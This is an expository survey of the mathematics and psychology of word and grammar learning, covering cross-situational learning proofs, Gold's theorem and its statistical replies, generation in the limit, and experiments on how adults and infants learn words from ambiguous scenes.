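Blythe, Smith and Smith (2010), in *Learning times for large lexicons through cross-situational learning*, concluded from calculations like these that slowness is not a reason to reject cross-situational learning, and that a child need not learn single words quickly to acquire a large vocabulary. They also considered learners with weaker methods, including a local learner that replaces a failed guess with a random meaning from the current situation. Such learners take longer, but with a finite number of meanings they can learn under the same conditions.

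### One common competitor

These calculations assume that the situation suggests every incidental meaning equally often. Vogt (2012), in *Exploring the Robustness of Cross-Situational Learning Under Zipfian Distributions*, called this unrealistic. A child who hears *papa* is more likely to have another man in view than a male lion. Vogt simulated learning 60,000 words when the frequencies of incidental meanings also followed Zipf's law. When each use of a word suggested 10 of 100 incidental meanings, learners had to hear about 100 million words, or 15,000 a day for 18 years. When each use suggested 20, they had to hear 2.9 billion, which over the same period would take 210 hours a day at 2,100 words an hour.

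The most common competing meaning causes the delay. If the learner draws 10 of 100 meanings, weighted by Zipf's law, that meaning is among them at least 88 percent of the time. If the learner draws 20, the figure is at least 98.6 percent, so the learner must wait a long time to hear a rare word without that meaning present.

Reisenauer, Smith and Blythe (2013), in *Stochastic dynamics of lexicon learning in an uncertain and nonuniform world*, showed mathematically that the most common competitor determines the learning time almost by itself. By the time the slowest learners have ruled it out, they have very probably ruled out the others. The formulas above therefore still work if *a* stands for the frequency of the most common competitor and *M* is set to 1. When ten of 100 meanings appear in each scene, *a* is 0.1 if all are equally likely but about 0.9 under Zipf's law, which explains how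 the earlier estimates could be so much more optimistic than Vogt's.

The objection is serious for a learner that treats each word separately, but it may not apply to people. In the experiments in *Cross-situational learning in a Zipfian environment*, adults usually learned better when words and meanings followed Zipf's law.

### Letting one word help another

Under mutual exclusivity, learning one word can help a learner learn others. In the version that Reisenauer and colleagues studied, a learner who has learned a word immediately strikes its meaning off every other word's list of possible meanings. This may leave another word with only one possible meaning, which the learner then strikes off the remaining lists, and so on.

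Suppose *dax* means "dog" and *wug* means "tree", and that a dog and a tree have both been in view every time someone said either word. The learner cannot work out what either word means. As soon as someone says *dax* with no tree in view, the learner knows that *dax* means "dog", and so that *wug* means "tree".

Reisenauer and colleagues call this kind of deadlock a candidate loop. A loop can contain any number of words, each of which still has the next word's meaning on its list. They proved that a learner who has heard every word, and whose remaining wrong meanings all belong to other words, knows the whole vocabulary if and only if no loops remain. If the learner does not know some word, that word's list contains another word's meaning. The learner cannot know the other word either, or it would have struck that meaning out. The other word's list must therefore also contain another word's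 meaning, and so on. Since the number of words is finite, this chain eventually returns to a word already in it, forming a loop. Conversely, the learner can settle a word in a loop only after settling the next one, so it cannot settle any of them until a situation breaks the loop.

If the meanings of common words are also the common competitors, the slowest loop to break is the one between the two most common words. The learner hears those words very often, so even this loop usually breaks early. Reisenauer and colleagues found a sharp threshold for how often the most common competitor can be present. If it is present in less than a fraction 1 − 2/(3*W*) of uses (over 99.99 percent for 60,000 words), the learner has learned all the words about as soon as it has heard each one once. Under Zipf's law this takes about 9 million words, well below the lower estimate of what children hear. Above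 the threshold learning is slower, but still more than *W* times faster than without mutual exclusivity.

This gain depends on how well common words match common meanings. If all words are equally common and all meanings equally likely to come up, mutual exclusivity only about halves the learning time. The model also assumes the learner can instantly apply each discovery to its whole vocabulary, which children may not be able to do. A strict version of the rule would stop a child who knows *couch* from ever learning *sofa*. The rule also eliminates only meanings that have words, so it cannot eliminate meanings such as "undetached rabbit part".

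A softer rule would avoid the trouble with synonyms. *Symbol emergence as interpersonal cross-situational learning* (2023) describes a probabilistic model that lowers the probability of assigning a word to a category according to how well the word already fits all the categories. New words are therefore more likely to go to categories that lack a well-established word, but no pairing is ruled out.

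### When memory fades

An eliminative learner needs an excellent memory. A child may hear a rare word once a month, and would have to remember from one use to the next which meanings had been present every time. Holehouse and Blythe asked how much forgetting the learner can tolerate.

Holehouse and Blythe's learner keeps a strength for every pairing of a word with a meaning. The strength goes up by 1 whenever the word occurs in a situation that suggests the meaning, and it decays exponentially between uses. If the learner rules out any meaning that is weaker than another, forgetting makes no difference, because the true meaning is always at least as strong as its competitors, and a competitor becomes weaker the first time the word occurs in a situation that doesn't suggest it. Holehouse and Blythe therefore had the learner rule out a meaning only when the gap in strength reaches a threshold,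 Γ. When Γ is below 1, the learner behaves like the original one.

Suppose Γ is 1.5 and memories have a lifetime of 100 days, so a strength falls to about 37 percent of its value in that time. When someone uses the word and a competitor is missing, the gap between the true meaning and the competitor becomes 1, then shrinks. A second miss adds 1 to whatever is left. The gap reaches 1.5 only if at least 0.5 is left, so the second miss must come within about 69 days of the first, though more misses can make up for longer delays. This slows the learning of rare words most. If Γ is higher, the learner needs several misses close together, and the learning time rises faster than exponentially with Γ.

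Holehouse and Blythe took 100 days as a generous limit for memory, because experiments suggest that 18-month-olds retain a learned word for about 10 weeks. At the higher estimate of how much speech children hear, the learner could acquire 60,000 words if Γ was low and the most common competitor was present in less than about 80 percent of uses. With unlimited memory, this threshold rose to about 90 percent. When Γ reached 5, the learner could tolerate almost no competition. At the lower estimate of speech, it needed memories lasting a couple of years to acquire 60,000 words, although it could learn 30,000 under conditions close to those that allowed 60,000 at the higher estimate.

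Mutual exclusivity helped here too by making the competitor's frequency almost irrelevant. The learner then succeeded if Γ was below 5 at the higher estimate of speech and below 2 at the lower one.

The learner forgets less than it seems to, because it never reconsiders a meaning it has ruled out. Holehouse and Blythe acknowledge that this is a hidden form of long-term memory. They also note that exponential decay has little experimental support, but most alternatives that psychologists have proposed preserve old memories better, so assuming exponential decay probably makes the learner's task harder than it needs to be.

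### Infinitely many possible meanings

*Word learning under infinite uncertainty* (Blythe, Smith and Smith, 2014) proves that even if a word has infinitely many possible meanings on every occasion, it does not follow that a child must exclude most of them in advance to learn it. Many psychologists have inferred from Quine's "gavagai" both that words have infinitely many possible meanings and that learning them would be impossible without such exclusion.

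They considered a single word, so *t* now counts uses of that word. Number its incidental meanings 1, 2, 3 and so on, usually starting with the one that comes up most often. The residual plausibility *p*ₘ(*t*) of meaning *m* is the probability that it is still on the learner's list after *t* uses, given that the learner has struck out all the meanings numbered before it. The probability that the learner knows the word is the infinite product

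*L*(*t*) = [1 − *p*₁(*t*)] × [1 − *p*₂(*t*)] × [1 − *p*₃(*t*)] × …

Let *S*(*t*) be the sum of all the residual plausibilities. By the theorem, the learning time is finite if and only if *S*(*t*) goes to zero as *t* increases. A finite learning time means that for any ε above zero, all but a fraction ε of learners will know the word after some finite number of uses.

The proof shows that *L*(*t*) lies between two bounds:

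1 − *S*(*t*) ≤ *L*(*t*) ≤ e^(−*S*(*t*))

If *S*(*t*) goes to zero, the lower bound forces *L*(*t*) up to 1. If it does not, the upper bound keeps *L*(*t*) below 1, and some fixed share of learners will not know the word however long they listen. When the number of incidental meanings is finite and each is sometimes missing, *S*(*t*) always goes to zero. When the number is infinite, each term of *S*(*t*) can go to zero while the sum does not.

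Suppose wrong meaning *m* comes up with probability 0.99 × *m*^(−0.01), independently of the others. The first wrong meaning comes up in 99 percent of uses and the millionth in 86 percent, and the average number per use is infinite. For the first 100 uses, infinitely many wrong meanings remain on the list. After 101 uses, the average number remaining is about 36, and after 200 it is about 0.2. From then on, the learner is mostly waiting for a use in which the most common wrong meaning does not come up. With ε = 0.01, ruling out that meaning takes about ln 0.01/ln 0.99, or 458 uses, and the infinitely many others add only about 5.

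The probabilities must fall to zero fast enough, though. If meaning *m* comes up with probability 0.9 × ln 2/ln(*m* + 1), then *S*(*t*) is infinite for every *t*, and nobody ever learns the word. The millionth meaning comes up in less than 5 percent of uses, and the power law in the previous example gives lower probabilities only after about the 10³⁰⁰th meaning, but in an infinite list those later meanings decide the outcome. With up to about 10¹⁸ meanings, a learner facing the logarithmic probabilities would need only about 44 uses. No child considers 10¹⁸ meanings for a word, so the failure is mainly of mathematical interest.

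In practice, the true meaning may not come up every time a word is used. Parents often talk about things that are not in view, and a learner that works by elimination will permanently rule out the true meaning if it is absent once. Blythe and colleagues therefore simulated a learner that keeps one guess at a time. When the situation does not suggest that guess, the learner replaces it with the meaning in the current situation that has accompanied the word most often. With 100 possible meanings, this learner succeeded even when the true meaning came up in fewer than half of the word's uses, as long as no other meaning came up more often.

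Learning takes longer as a result. Suppose the true meaning comes up in 50 percent of uses and a single competitor in 45 percent, independently. A learner that compares the two counts needs about 1,100 uses before the true meaning is ahead with 99 percent probability. If the true meaning always came up and the competitor did so 90 percent of the time, an eliminative learner would need 44 uses to rule out the competitor with the same probability.

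### Meanings that always go together

All of these results require every wrong meaning to be absent some of the times the word is used. If a wrong meaning comes up every time, its residual plausibility stays at 1, so *S*(*t*) never falls below 1. Quine's undetached rabbit parts would be such a meaning if the learner's list depended only on what is in view.

Blythe and colleagues accept this point of Quine's, but they reply that the list contains only meanings the learner thinks of, which need not include everything true of the scene. If rabbit parts fail to come to mind in even one use in 100, 458 uses are enough for the learner to rule them out. Strange meanings also may not slow learning when the word means something else. If a child thinks of rabbit parts only when also thinking of rabbits, then while learning the word for "fence" the child rules out rabbit parts no later than rabbits.

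More ordinary meanings cause the same difficulty. People who hear a word for "animal" will also hear it used for dogs and can rule out "rabbit", but hearing a word for "rabbit" never rules out "animal", because every rabbit is an animal. The eliminative learner cannot use the fact that it has heard the word only for rabbits. A Bayesian learner can, because an unbroken run of rabbits would be a surprising coincidence if the word meant "animal". The same reasoning led it to prefer the smaller of two grammars earlier. Mutual exclusivity would also help if the child already had a word for "animal".

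So the learner has to rank the possible meanings, but it does not have to exclude any in advance. Experiments suggest several sources for the ranking, including the speaker's gaze and the grammar of the sentence. The ranking can be so weak that infinitely many wrong meanings come to mind at every use, as long as it favours the true meaning in the long run. If a language had a word for undetached rabbit parts, children who thought of rabbits more readily than of their parts would take the word to mean "rabbit", and further uses would only confirm the mistake. Blythe and colleagues expect that such a word would change its meaning as new generations learned it, so languages should end up with words that suit their learners' ranking.

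## Proofs about learning a grammar from example sentences

Hearing a word used for rabbits never rules out that it means "animal". Similarly, hearing the sentences of one language never rules out a larger language that contains them all. In 1967, E. Mark Gold treated this second problem mathematically by asking which collections of languages a learner can tell apart from examples alone.

In Gold's model, a language is a set of sentences. The learner has a list of candidate languages, and a speaker uses one of them, the target. The speaker produces the target's sentences one at a time, in any order and with any number of repeats, as long as every sentence eventually appears. After each sentence, the learner guesses a language. If every guess from some point on is correct, the learner has identified the language in the limit, even if it doesn't know that it has reached that point. To identify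 a whole collection of languages, a single learner must succeed with every language in it, whatever order the speaker chooses.

Only the overlaps between languages matter here, so numbers can stand in for sentences. For each *i* = 0, 1, 2, …, let Lᵢ be all integers from −*i* upward, so L₀ starts at 0 and L₁ at −1. Each of these languages lies inside the next, and all of them lie inside Z, the set of all integers.

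Without Z, the learner can succeed by guessing the language that starts at the smallest number it has heard, or L₀ if it has heard no negative numbers. If the target is L₇, the speaker must eventually say −7, and from then on the learner guesses L₇. So having infinitely many candidates does not by itself prevent learning.

### The speaker who defeats every learner

If Z is added to the collection, no learner can identify every language in it. Suppose a learner can identify every Lᵢ. The speaker says 0, 1, 2, 3 and continues upward. If this went on forever, the language would be L₀, so the learner must at some point guess L₀. As soon as it does, the speaker says −1 and then continues upward from where they left off. The examples now fit L₁, so the learner must eventually guess L₁, and the speaker then says −2. If the speaker goes on like this, every integer comes up, which makes the target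 Z, but the learner keeps guessing one Lᵢ after another and never settles on Z.

Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, uses essentially this proof to correct some common misreadings. The proof holds for any learner, including one that prefers simple grammars or has limited memory. The complexity of the individual languages is also irrelevant. If there were infinitely many languages and no two shared a sentence, a learner could identify the right one from a single sentence, however complex each language was. Giving the learner meanings does not help either, because a "sentence" in the model can include its meaning and the situation in which someone said it.

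Gold's own version covers any collection that contains every finite language and at least one infinite one. Two such collections are the languages of all finite-state grammars, which build sentences word by word, and the languages of all context-free grammars, which can nest phrases inside phrases.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections a learner can identify. Every language in the collection must have a tell-tale, a finite set of its sentences that no smaller language inside it fully contains. The tell-tale of L₇ is −7, because every language on the list that contains −7 contains all of L₇. Z has no tell-tale, because any finite set of whole numbers has a smallest member, and some Lᵢ starts at or below that number and so contains the whole set.

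If the list of candidates is finite, every language on it has a tell-tale. To build one, take a sentence from the language for each smaller candidate it contains, choosing a sentence that the smaller candidate lacks. If the candidates are L₀ to L₉ and Z, −10 is a tell-tale for Z. The learner can put smaller languages before larger ones and always guess the first that fits the sentences so far, which is the Subset Principle again. Gold's theorem therefore doesn't apply to a theory with finitely many yes-or-no parameters, but it doesn't apply to an arbitrary list of four million grammars either.

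Identification in the limit sets no maximum on how many sentences a learner may need, though. If the only candidates are L₀ and Z, a speaker of Z can say a million positive numbers before the first negative one. But children learn from a limited number of sentences. Johnson cites an estimate that a child has acquired a language after about 4.3 million.

A learner allowed more than one guess at a time can do better. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari (2025), in *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit*, let the learner make *k* guesses at each step and require only that, from some point on, at least one of them be right. Two guesses are enough in the number example, where one guess is always Z and the other is the language that starts at the smallest number heard. More generally, *k* guesses are enough if and only if the collection can be split into *k* parts that a learner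 could identify separately with one guess each. For some collections, no finite *k* is enough. The learner never finds out which of its guesses is right, so a child who had to speak would still need a way to choose one.

### From the theorem to innate limits

Johnson reconstructs the usual argument from Gold's theorem to innate knowledge. If the child could consider any language, the candidates would form a collection like the one with Z in it. Nobody could learn such a collection without negative evidence, which is information about what the language excludes. Children get little or no negative evidence, yet they learn their languages, so something must limit the candidates. These limits are probably innate, since children need them early and the limits seem complicated.

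Negative evidence would solve the number problem. The learner could guess Z until someone told it that some number was not in the language, and from then on guess the language that starts at the smallest number heard. The philosophers Jesse Prinz and Fiona Cowie replied to the argument by saying that children have an indirect form of negative evidence, because they can notice that a kind of sentence never comes up. Johnson points out that this fails as a reply to the theorem. Gold's speaker can withhold −1 for as long as necessary, so its absence is never reliable evidence.

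Johnson makes a better objection, which is that the argument uses "learnable" in two senses. In Gold's sense, a learner must succeed with every possible order of sentences, including one designed to mislead it, but has no time limit. Children succeed in normal surroundings, within a few years, and arrive at a language close enough to the one around them. Neither kind of success implies the other, so the fact that children learn languages is no evidence that human languages are learnable in Gold's sense, and the argument fails without that step. The theorem also has no bearing on whether limits on the candidate languages are innate or learned.

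A second mistake is to treat a limit on what a learner can learn as a limit on what it can guess. Clark and Lappin (2013), in *Complexity in Language Acquisition*, distinguish the hypothesis class, which contains all the languages a learner might guess, from the learnable class, which contains those it is sure to learn. For example, a learner might guess Z for as long as the numbers arrive in the order 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on, and after the first departure from this order guess the language that starts at the smallest number heard. Its hypothesis class includes Z, but its learnable class does not, because it will fail to learn Z from a speaker who uses another order.

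Clark and Lappin also describe a learner that only memorises the sentences it hears. It could represent any finite language, but after 1,000 examples it cannot have learned a language of a million sentences, even though nothing inside it describes that limit. So even if human languages form a small and special class, it does not follow that children know what the class is. Gold drew that conclusion. The limits could instead be a side effect of how children learn, which may or may not be innate.

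### Counting what speakers do not say

Gold suggested three ways around his negative result, and *Computational models of syntactic acquisition* (Yang, 2011) uses them to organise later work. The class of human languages may be much smaller than the classes in the theorem, the child may receive negative evidence, or the order in which sentences come up may be restricted. The statistical replies take the third approach, replacing the malicious speaker with one who produces sentences according to a probability distribution.

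James Horning gave the first such reply in his doctoral thesis, *A Study of Grammatical Inference* (1969). He assumes that every rule of a context-free grammar has a probability and that the speaker draws each sentence independently from the target grammar. The learner has a numbered list of grammars, arranged roughly from most to least probable, and knows the prior probability of each.

Horning shows why a learner cannot always succeed by guessing the first grammar on a list that fits the examples. Z must appear somewhere on any list, perhaps in 100th place. Because Z fits every example, the learner never gets past it and can guess at most 99 of the Lᵢ. The learner therefore has to consider both whether each grammar allows the examples and how well it predicts them, as Bayes' rule does.

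As in Pearl's example of two grammars, examples that fit both languages then favour the smaller one. If speakers of Z say a negative number a third of the time, and speakers of L₀ say only non-negative numbers, in the same relative proportions as speakers of Z, then 20 non-negative numbers in a row multiply the odds in favour of L₀ by about 3,300.

If the target is Z, the Lᵢ that starts at the smallest number heard so far always fits slightly better. But the priors of infinitely many candidates must add up to 1, so the priors of L₁₀₀, L₁₀₀₀ and so on have to shrink towards zero. The improvement in fit is usually too small to make up for this. Horning proved that, in general, as long as the right grammar's prior is not zero, the probability of guessing anything but the best grammar goes to zero, so a bad choice of priors only delays learning.

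His worked example uses ten strings of letters, such as *aa*, *baba* and *bbaba*, all with an even number of *a*'s. A grammar that allows every string of *a*'s and *b*'s takes 15 bits to write down, and one that allows only strings with an even number of *a*'s takes 23. With the first grammar, the speaker has four equally likely options for each of the 32 letters in the sample, so each letter takes 2 bits. With the second there are three options, so each letter takes about 1.58 bits. The grammar and sample together take 79 bits with the first grammar and about 74 with the second, so the stricter grammar is about 40 times as probable after ten examples, with no information about which strings are forbidden.

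Random sampling is not enough by itself. Charikar and colleagues report that if speakers may use the sentences of a language with any probabilities, then for any collection of languages that is unidentifiable in Gold's sense, no learner's probability of error goes to zero for every language in the collection. Any run of numbers that looks like L₅ might come from a speaker of Z who says numbers below −5 extremely rarely. It helps Horning's learner that every grammar on its list comes with definite probabilities, so the learner can calculate how much the absence of a sentence should count. Yang objects that very little is known about the probabilities with which people produce sentences, and that context-free grammars are inadequate for human languages in any case.

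Later proofs need weaker assumptions. *'Ideal learning' of natural language* (Chater and Vitányi, 2007) allows the corpus to come from any computable process with random input, and sentences may depend on one another, as they do in conversation. The learner's hypotheses are computer programs, and it prefers the shortest one that accounts for everything heard so far. It aims to predict what comes next rather than to identify the grammar.

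If the corpus is a string of 0s and 1s, the learner's squared errors in predicting the probability of each symbol have a finite expected total, even over an infinite corpus. The total is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. For a program of a million bits, the expected squared error could therefore be 0.01 or more for at most about 35 million symbols. However, no computer can carry out the method, because no general procedure can find the shortest program.

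Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2010), in *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, removed this drawback but went back to assuming that sentences are independent. Their only other assumption is that a computer could calculate the probability of each sentence. Their algorithm almost surely settles on the exact probabilities the speaker uses, not just the right set of sentences. The proof relies on the strong law of large numbers, by which each sentence's share of the sample approaches its probability, so wrong candidates eventually fit badly. The ranking of candidates affects only how soon the learner succeeds. In *Identification of probabilities*, Vitányi and Chater again stress that computability assumptions are crucial because they make the problem much simpler.

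These results qualify Pearl's conclusion that attention to probabilities does not help much unless something restricts the hypothesis space. The conclusion is correct about random sampling alone, but Hsu and colleagues restrict the space only to what a computer could calculate, a far weaker restriction than anything linguists mean by Universal Grammar.

### Speaking a language without identifying it

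In 2024 Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan kept Gold's malicious speaker but changed the learner's goal. After each example, the learner produces a sentence of its own instead of naming the language. It succeeds if, from some point on, every sentence it produces belongs to the target language and is not among the examples so far. They called this generation in the limit and proved that it is possible for every countable collection of infinite languages, meaning every collection whose languages can be put in a numbered list.

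For the number languages, the learner can add one to the largest number it has heard and name the result. That number is always new, and it belongs to the target because every language on the list that contains a number also contains all larger ones. The learner is right from the first step without ever finding out which language it is speaking.

For other collections, the learner goes down its list, considering one more candidate at each step. It keeps a candidate that fits the examples and lies inside every candidate already kept, then produces a new sentence from the last one kept. It eventually keeps the target, because the examples rule out any earlier candidate that lacks one of the target's sentences, and the remaining earlier candidates contain the target. Any candidate it keeps after the target lies inside the target, so the sentences it produces are valid.

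This safety reduces coverage. Suppose the speaker alternates between saying the next power of ten and filling in the smallest gap among the numbers so far. The "plus one" learner names 2, 11, 101, 1,001 and so on, a share of the language that shrinks toward zero. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, note that the original method can fail in the same way. To measure coverage, they list the sentences of the language in a fixed order and take the share of the first *N* that the learner ever produces. The lower density is the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as *N* grows.

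Kleinberg and Wei proved that a learner can always reach a lower density of 1/2, up from 1/8 in their earlier work. No learner can guarantee more, because the speaker could say about half the sentences first even if the learner knew the language. If the speaker leaves some sentences out forever, and the speaker's own sentences have a lower density of α, the learner can still reach α/2.

Density is an average, so a learner can have a density of 1 and still leave out long stretches of a language. For example, it could name every positive number except 1,024 to 1,034, 2,048 to 2,059 and so on, leaving out a slightly longer stretch after each power of two. *Validity, Sparse Holes, and Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) shows that for some collections of languages, any learner that eventually produces only valid sentences must leave arbitrarily large regions of the language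 almost empty.

*Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations* (Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell, 2026) allows the learner to keep making mistakes forever, provided their share of its output goes to zero. When the speaker reveals almost nothing, this learner's coverage can approach 100 percent, while the guaranteed coverage for a learner that must eventually stop making mistakes approaches zero.

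With the number languages, for example, the learner could usually name one more than the largest number so far, but at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on try the next unused number from the list 0, −1, 1, −2, 2 and so on. If the target is Z, it eventually names every number the speaker leaves out. If the target is L₀, it makes infinitely many mistakes, but at most about 20 in the first million steps. A weakness of the coverage measure is that it includes everything the learner will ever say, however late, so a learner can score close to 100 percent while covering very little in any realistic length of time. Even so, Strauss and colleagues report that guaranteeing full coverage without such mistakes is as hard as identifying the language.

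All these learners can look back at everything they have heard. *On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that remembers only the current example. If it hears 5 and answers 6, the speaker may already have said 6, but an infinite set such as "all numbers above 5" always contains numbers the speaker has not yet said. The paper proves that a successful learner that answers with infinite sets exists for every countable collection of languages, provided the speaker repeats no sentence infinitely often.

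Coverage falls much more. For arbitrary countable collections of languages, a learner without memory cannot guarantee any positive density. For any five languages, it can guarantee sets that infinitely often cover at least a sixth of the target. Remembering the last thousand examples does not improve this guarantee, because the speaker can put enough uninformative sentences between the informative ones. If the learner can choose which examples to keep, one example raises the guarantee to a third, two raise it to a half, and three raise it to the whole language.

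A learner that remembers only its previous guess can fail to identify the target language exactly, even when there are only three possible languages. For any finite collection of languages, however, such a learner can settle on a language that differs from the target in only finitely many sentences.

### The cost of searching the list

All the positive results assume that the learner already has, in some form, a collection of candidate languages. This assumption can be weak, because the collection can include every language with computable probabilities. The proofs therefore refute the claim that learning a grammar from positive evidence is logically impossible without innate, language-specific limits. They do not show that a child could do it, because searching such a broad collection takes an enormous amount of time.

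Horning ran into this problem with his strings of *a*'s and *b*'s. Between several hundred and a few thousand finite-state grammars were no more complex than the right one, and only about 20 of them fitted the ten examples. He expected millions or billions of candidates for grammars just two or three times as complex. Yang therefore treats such results as proofs that a learner exists rather than as models of how children learn.

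Clark and Lappin argue that this computational cost, rather than the lack of negative evidence, is the real problem of language acquisition. They report that nearly all known efficient algorithms for learning grammars rely on patterns that learners can observe directly in sentences. One algorithm assumes that if two strings of words share even one context, they can replace each other everywhere. This makes learning fast, but the assumption is false for English, where *I saw him*, *I saw Mary* and *Mary left* are grammatical but *him left* is not. An efficient learner for human languages would need a subtler assumption. Clark and Lappin think that it would still concern observable patterns and that learning is mainly data-driven.

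Hsu and colleagues describe a way to estimate how much evidence a learner needs for a particular rule, which is a separate question from how much computation learning takes. English speakers say *I'm gonna leave* but not *I'm gonna the store*. A grammar that includes this restriction takes more bits to write down than one that allows *gonna* everywhere, but it encodes each *gonna* before a verb in slightly fewer bits, because it describes actual usage more accurately. The learner should adopt the restriction once the total bits saved exceed the extra bits needed to write it down.

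Using word frequencies from a collection of 385 million words of American English, mostly written, they estimate how long 17 such constructions would take to learn. Some would take a few years, others longer than a human lifetime. They trust the ranking more than the number of years, which roughly halves if the learner's grammar contains 200 symbols instead of 100,000. The calculation also assumes that the learner is already comparing the right two grammars, one with the restriction and one without, so it leaves out the time needed to think of the restriction.

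## Experiments on learning words from ambiguous scenes

The proofs about word learning depend on how often a real scene suggests wrong meanings along with the right one, and on how much people remember from one use of a word to the next. Both have to be measured. Psychologists have studied real scenes with home videos of parents and infants, and memory mostly with pictures on a screen.

### How much a real scene gives away

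In 1999 Gillette, Gleitman and colleagues published a method that puts adults in the position of a child who knows no words yet. An adult watches a muted video of a parent talking to a toddler and tries to guess the word the parent says when a beep sounds. Muting the speech makes the task realistic, because an infant learning its first words gets no help from the rest of the sentence.

In *How words can and cannot be learned by observation* (2011), Medina, Snedeker and colleagues divided 288 such videos among 37 adults. Each video lasted 40 seconds, and the missing word was one of the 24 most common nouns or 24 most common verbs in the recordings. They called a video highly informative if at least half of its viewers guessed the word, and uninformative if fewer than a third did. Seven percent of the videos were highly informative and 90 percent were uninformative. All the highly informative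 videos were for nouns that name whole objects, such as *ball* and *horse*. Even for nouns of this kind, there were about five uninformative videos for every highly informative one. Preschool children found the same videos easy or hard as adults did. They guessed 53 percent of the words correctly for the highly informative videos and 22 percent for the others.

"Uninformative" is a strong word for these videos, though. Viewers could answer with any English word, so a video that one viewer in five gets right has ruled out almost every other word. A learner who combined the evidence from several such videos might do well. *Propose but verify* (Trueswell, Medina and colleagues, 2013) notes that a book was in view in all of several randomly chosen clips in which a parent said *book*, while bowls, dogs and spoons appeared in only one or two. It also acknowledges that someone watching a video may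 not notice what the child in it notices.

Clear scenes may matter more than their number suggests. *The Effect of Number and Presentation Order of High-Constraint Sentences* describes a study by Cartmill and colleagues in which the quality, but not the quantity, of parents' speech to their children predicted the children's vocabulary three years later. Verbs are hard to guess from pictures alone. In the muted-video experiments of *Seeking Meaning* (2025), people's guesses about verbs were more accurate and more alike when they also had linguistic information.

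### Five videos of the same word

To see whether people combine information across scenes, Medina and colleagues replaced the beep with an invented word, such as *vash* for "shoe". New participants watched five videos for each word, mixed in with videos for other words, and wrote down a guess after every video. One group saw only uninformative videos. The other three groups saw four uninformative videos and one highly informative one, which came first, third or fifth depending on the group.

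A global learner should end up with the same answer whatever order the videos come in, but the participants did not. When the highly informative video came first, 66 percent of their guesses were right at that point, and 37 percent were right at the end. When it came third or fifth, only about 10 percent were right at the end. People who saw only uninformative videos did not improve.

The most informative guesses were those that followed a wrong guess. Only 11 percent of these were right, compared with 9 percent for people who had seen the same video on its own. Even when 65 percent of viewers had guessed right on one video, the other 35 percent did no better on the next than people who had never seen the first. If they had kept a few plausible alternatives in mind, the right one would often have been among them, which should have helped them on the next video.

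A local learner can still succeed if its wrong guesses soon fail, and they usually did. Of 1,536 wrong guesses, only 133 (about 9 percent) fitted the next video, even though Medina and colleagues counted a guess as fitting if just one of 12 earlier viewers had named the same thing. This rate is far below the 80 or 90 percent at which a common competitor made the learners in the proofs fail. But it is an average, and the time needed to learn the slowest words depends on the most persistent competitor.

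When the highly informative video came last, 47 percent of people's guesses about it were right if they had a break of one to three days before it, compared with 22 percent without a break. Their final answers also improved, from 10 to 18 percent correct, but this difference was not statistically significant. Medina and colleagues think the break helped by letting people forget their wrong guesses and start again. In Holehouse and Blythe's calculations, forgetting only slowed learning, because their learner had no wrong guess that could get in the way.

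### Learning from a few pictures at a time

Experiments with pictures had given a much more optimistic impression. Yu and Smith (2007), in *Rapid Word Learning Under Uncertainty via Cross-Situational Statistics*, gave 38 students less than six minutes to learn 18 invented words for unusual objects. On each trial the students saw two, three or four pictures and heard the same number of words, with no sign of which word went with which picture. Every word came up six times, always with its object in view. In the test, they heard one word at a time and picked its object from four pictures.

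The students did well, although many had said beforehand that they were sure they knew none of the words. Guessing at random among four pictures is right 25 percent of the time, so the table also shows the share of words that students must have known if they guessed on the rest.

| Objects in view during learning | Correct at test | Known, after allowing for guessing | Known by a single-guess learner with perfect memory |
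|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 85% | 98% |
| 3 | 76% | 68% | 88% |
| 4 | 53% | 37% | 76% |

The last column is for a local learner that picks each new guess at random. With four objects in view, its first guess is right one time in four. It keeps a wrong guess on the next trial only if the same object is there again, which has a probability of 3/17. After six trials the learner has the right object for 76 percent of the words.

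*The Pursuit of Word Meanings* (Stevens, Gleitman and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point with simulations, in which a learner that remembers one guess also does worse when more objects are in view. A global learner with perfect memory would know nearly every word in all three conditions. The students did worse than both, so either kind of learner needs an unreliable memory to match them, and we cannot tell from the final scores which kind they were. Yu and Smith had themselves made a similar point in *Modeling Cross-Situational Word–Referent Learning* (2012). They showed that a simple learner that counts co-occurrences can produce the same results as one that tests guesses, depending on how much it takes in on each trial and how it chooses an answer.

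In a second experiment, Yu and Smith always showed four objects but varied the number of words. Students learned about 9.5 of 18 words after hearing each six times, but only 5.5 of nine words after hearing each 12 times. Doubling the practice and halving the vocabulary made little difference to the proportion learned, probably because, as the proofs showed, wrong meanings do harm by recurring. On average, each wrong object is in view for three in eight uses of a word when there are nine words, but only three in 17 when there are 18.

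Infants can learn in this way too. In *Infants rapidly learn word-referent mappings via cross-situational statistics*, Smith and Yu (2008) showed 55 infants aged 12 or 14 months two shapes at a time while a voice said two invented words. The infants heard each of six words ten times in under four minutes. They then heard one word and saw its shape next to another shape. Forty-six of the 55 looked longer, on average, at the right shape. At each age the preference was reliable for four of the six words. Smith and Yu stress that the infants might have tested guesses or built up associations, and that their results don't show which. An infant could also look longer at the right shape without knowing that the word *means* the shape.

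### What people remember after a wrong guess

Trueswell and colleagues recorded a guess on every trial to find out what learners remember from one trial to the next. Fifteen students heard 12 invented words five times each, and each time guessed the word's meaning by clicking on one of five pictures of familiar things. One picture always showed the kind of thing the word referred to, and any other kind appeared with that word at most twice. The students slowly improved over the five rounds.

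Suppose a student hears *zud*, sees a bear, a door, a hand, a dog and a ball, and clicks on the door, which is wrong. Eleven other words later, *zud* comes up again, with a bear and four new things in view. A student who remembered even some of the first five objects should pick the bear more often than chance, which is 20 percent. Students were right 21 percent of the time after a wrong guess and 47 percent after a right one. It looks as if the student remembers only "door", and has to start again when there is no door. The group's gradual improvement is compatible with this, because in each round a few more students hit on the right object by luck and then keep it. But students forgot their guesses, even right ones, about as often as they remembered them.

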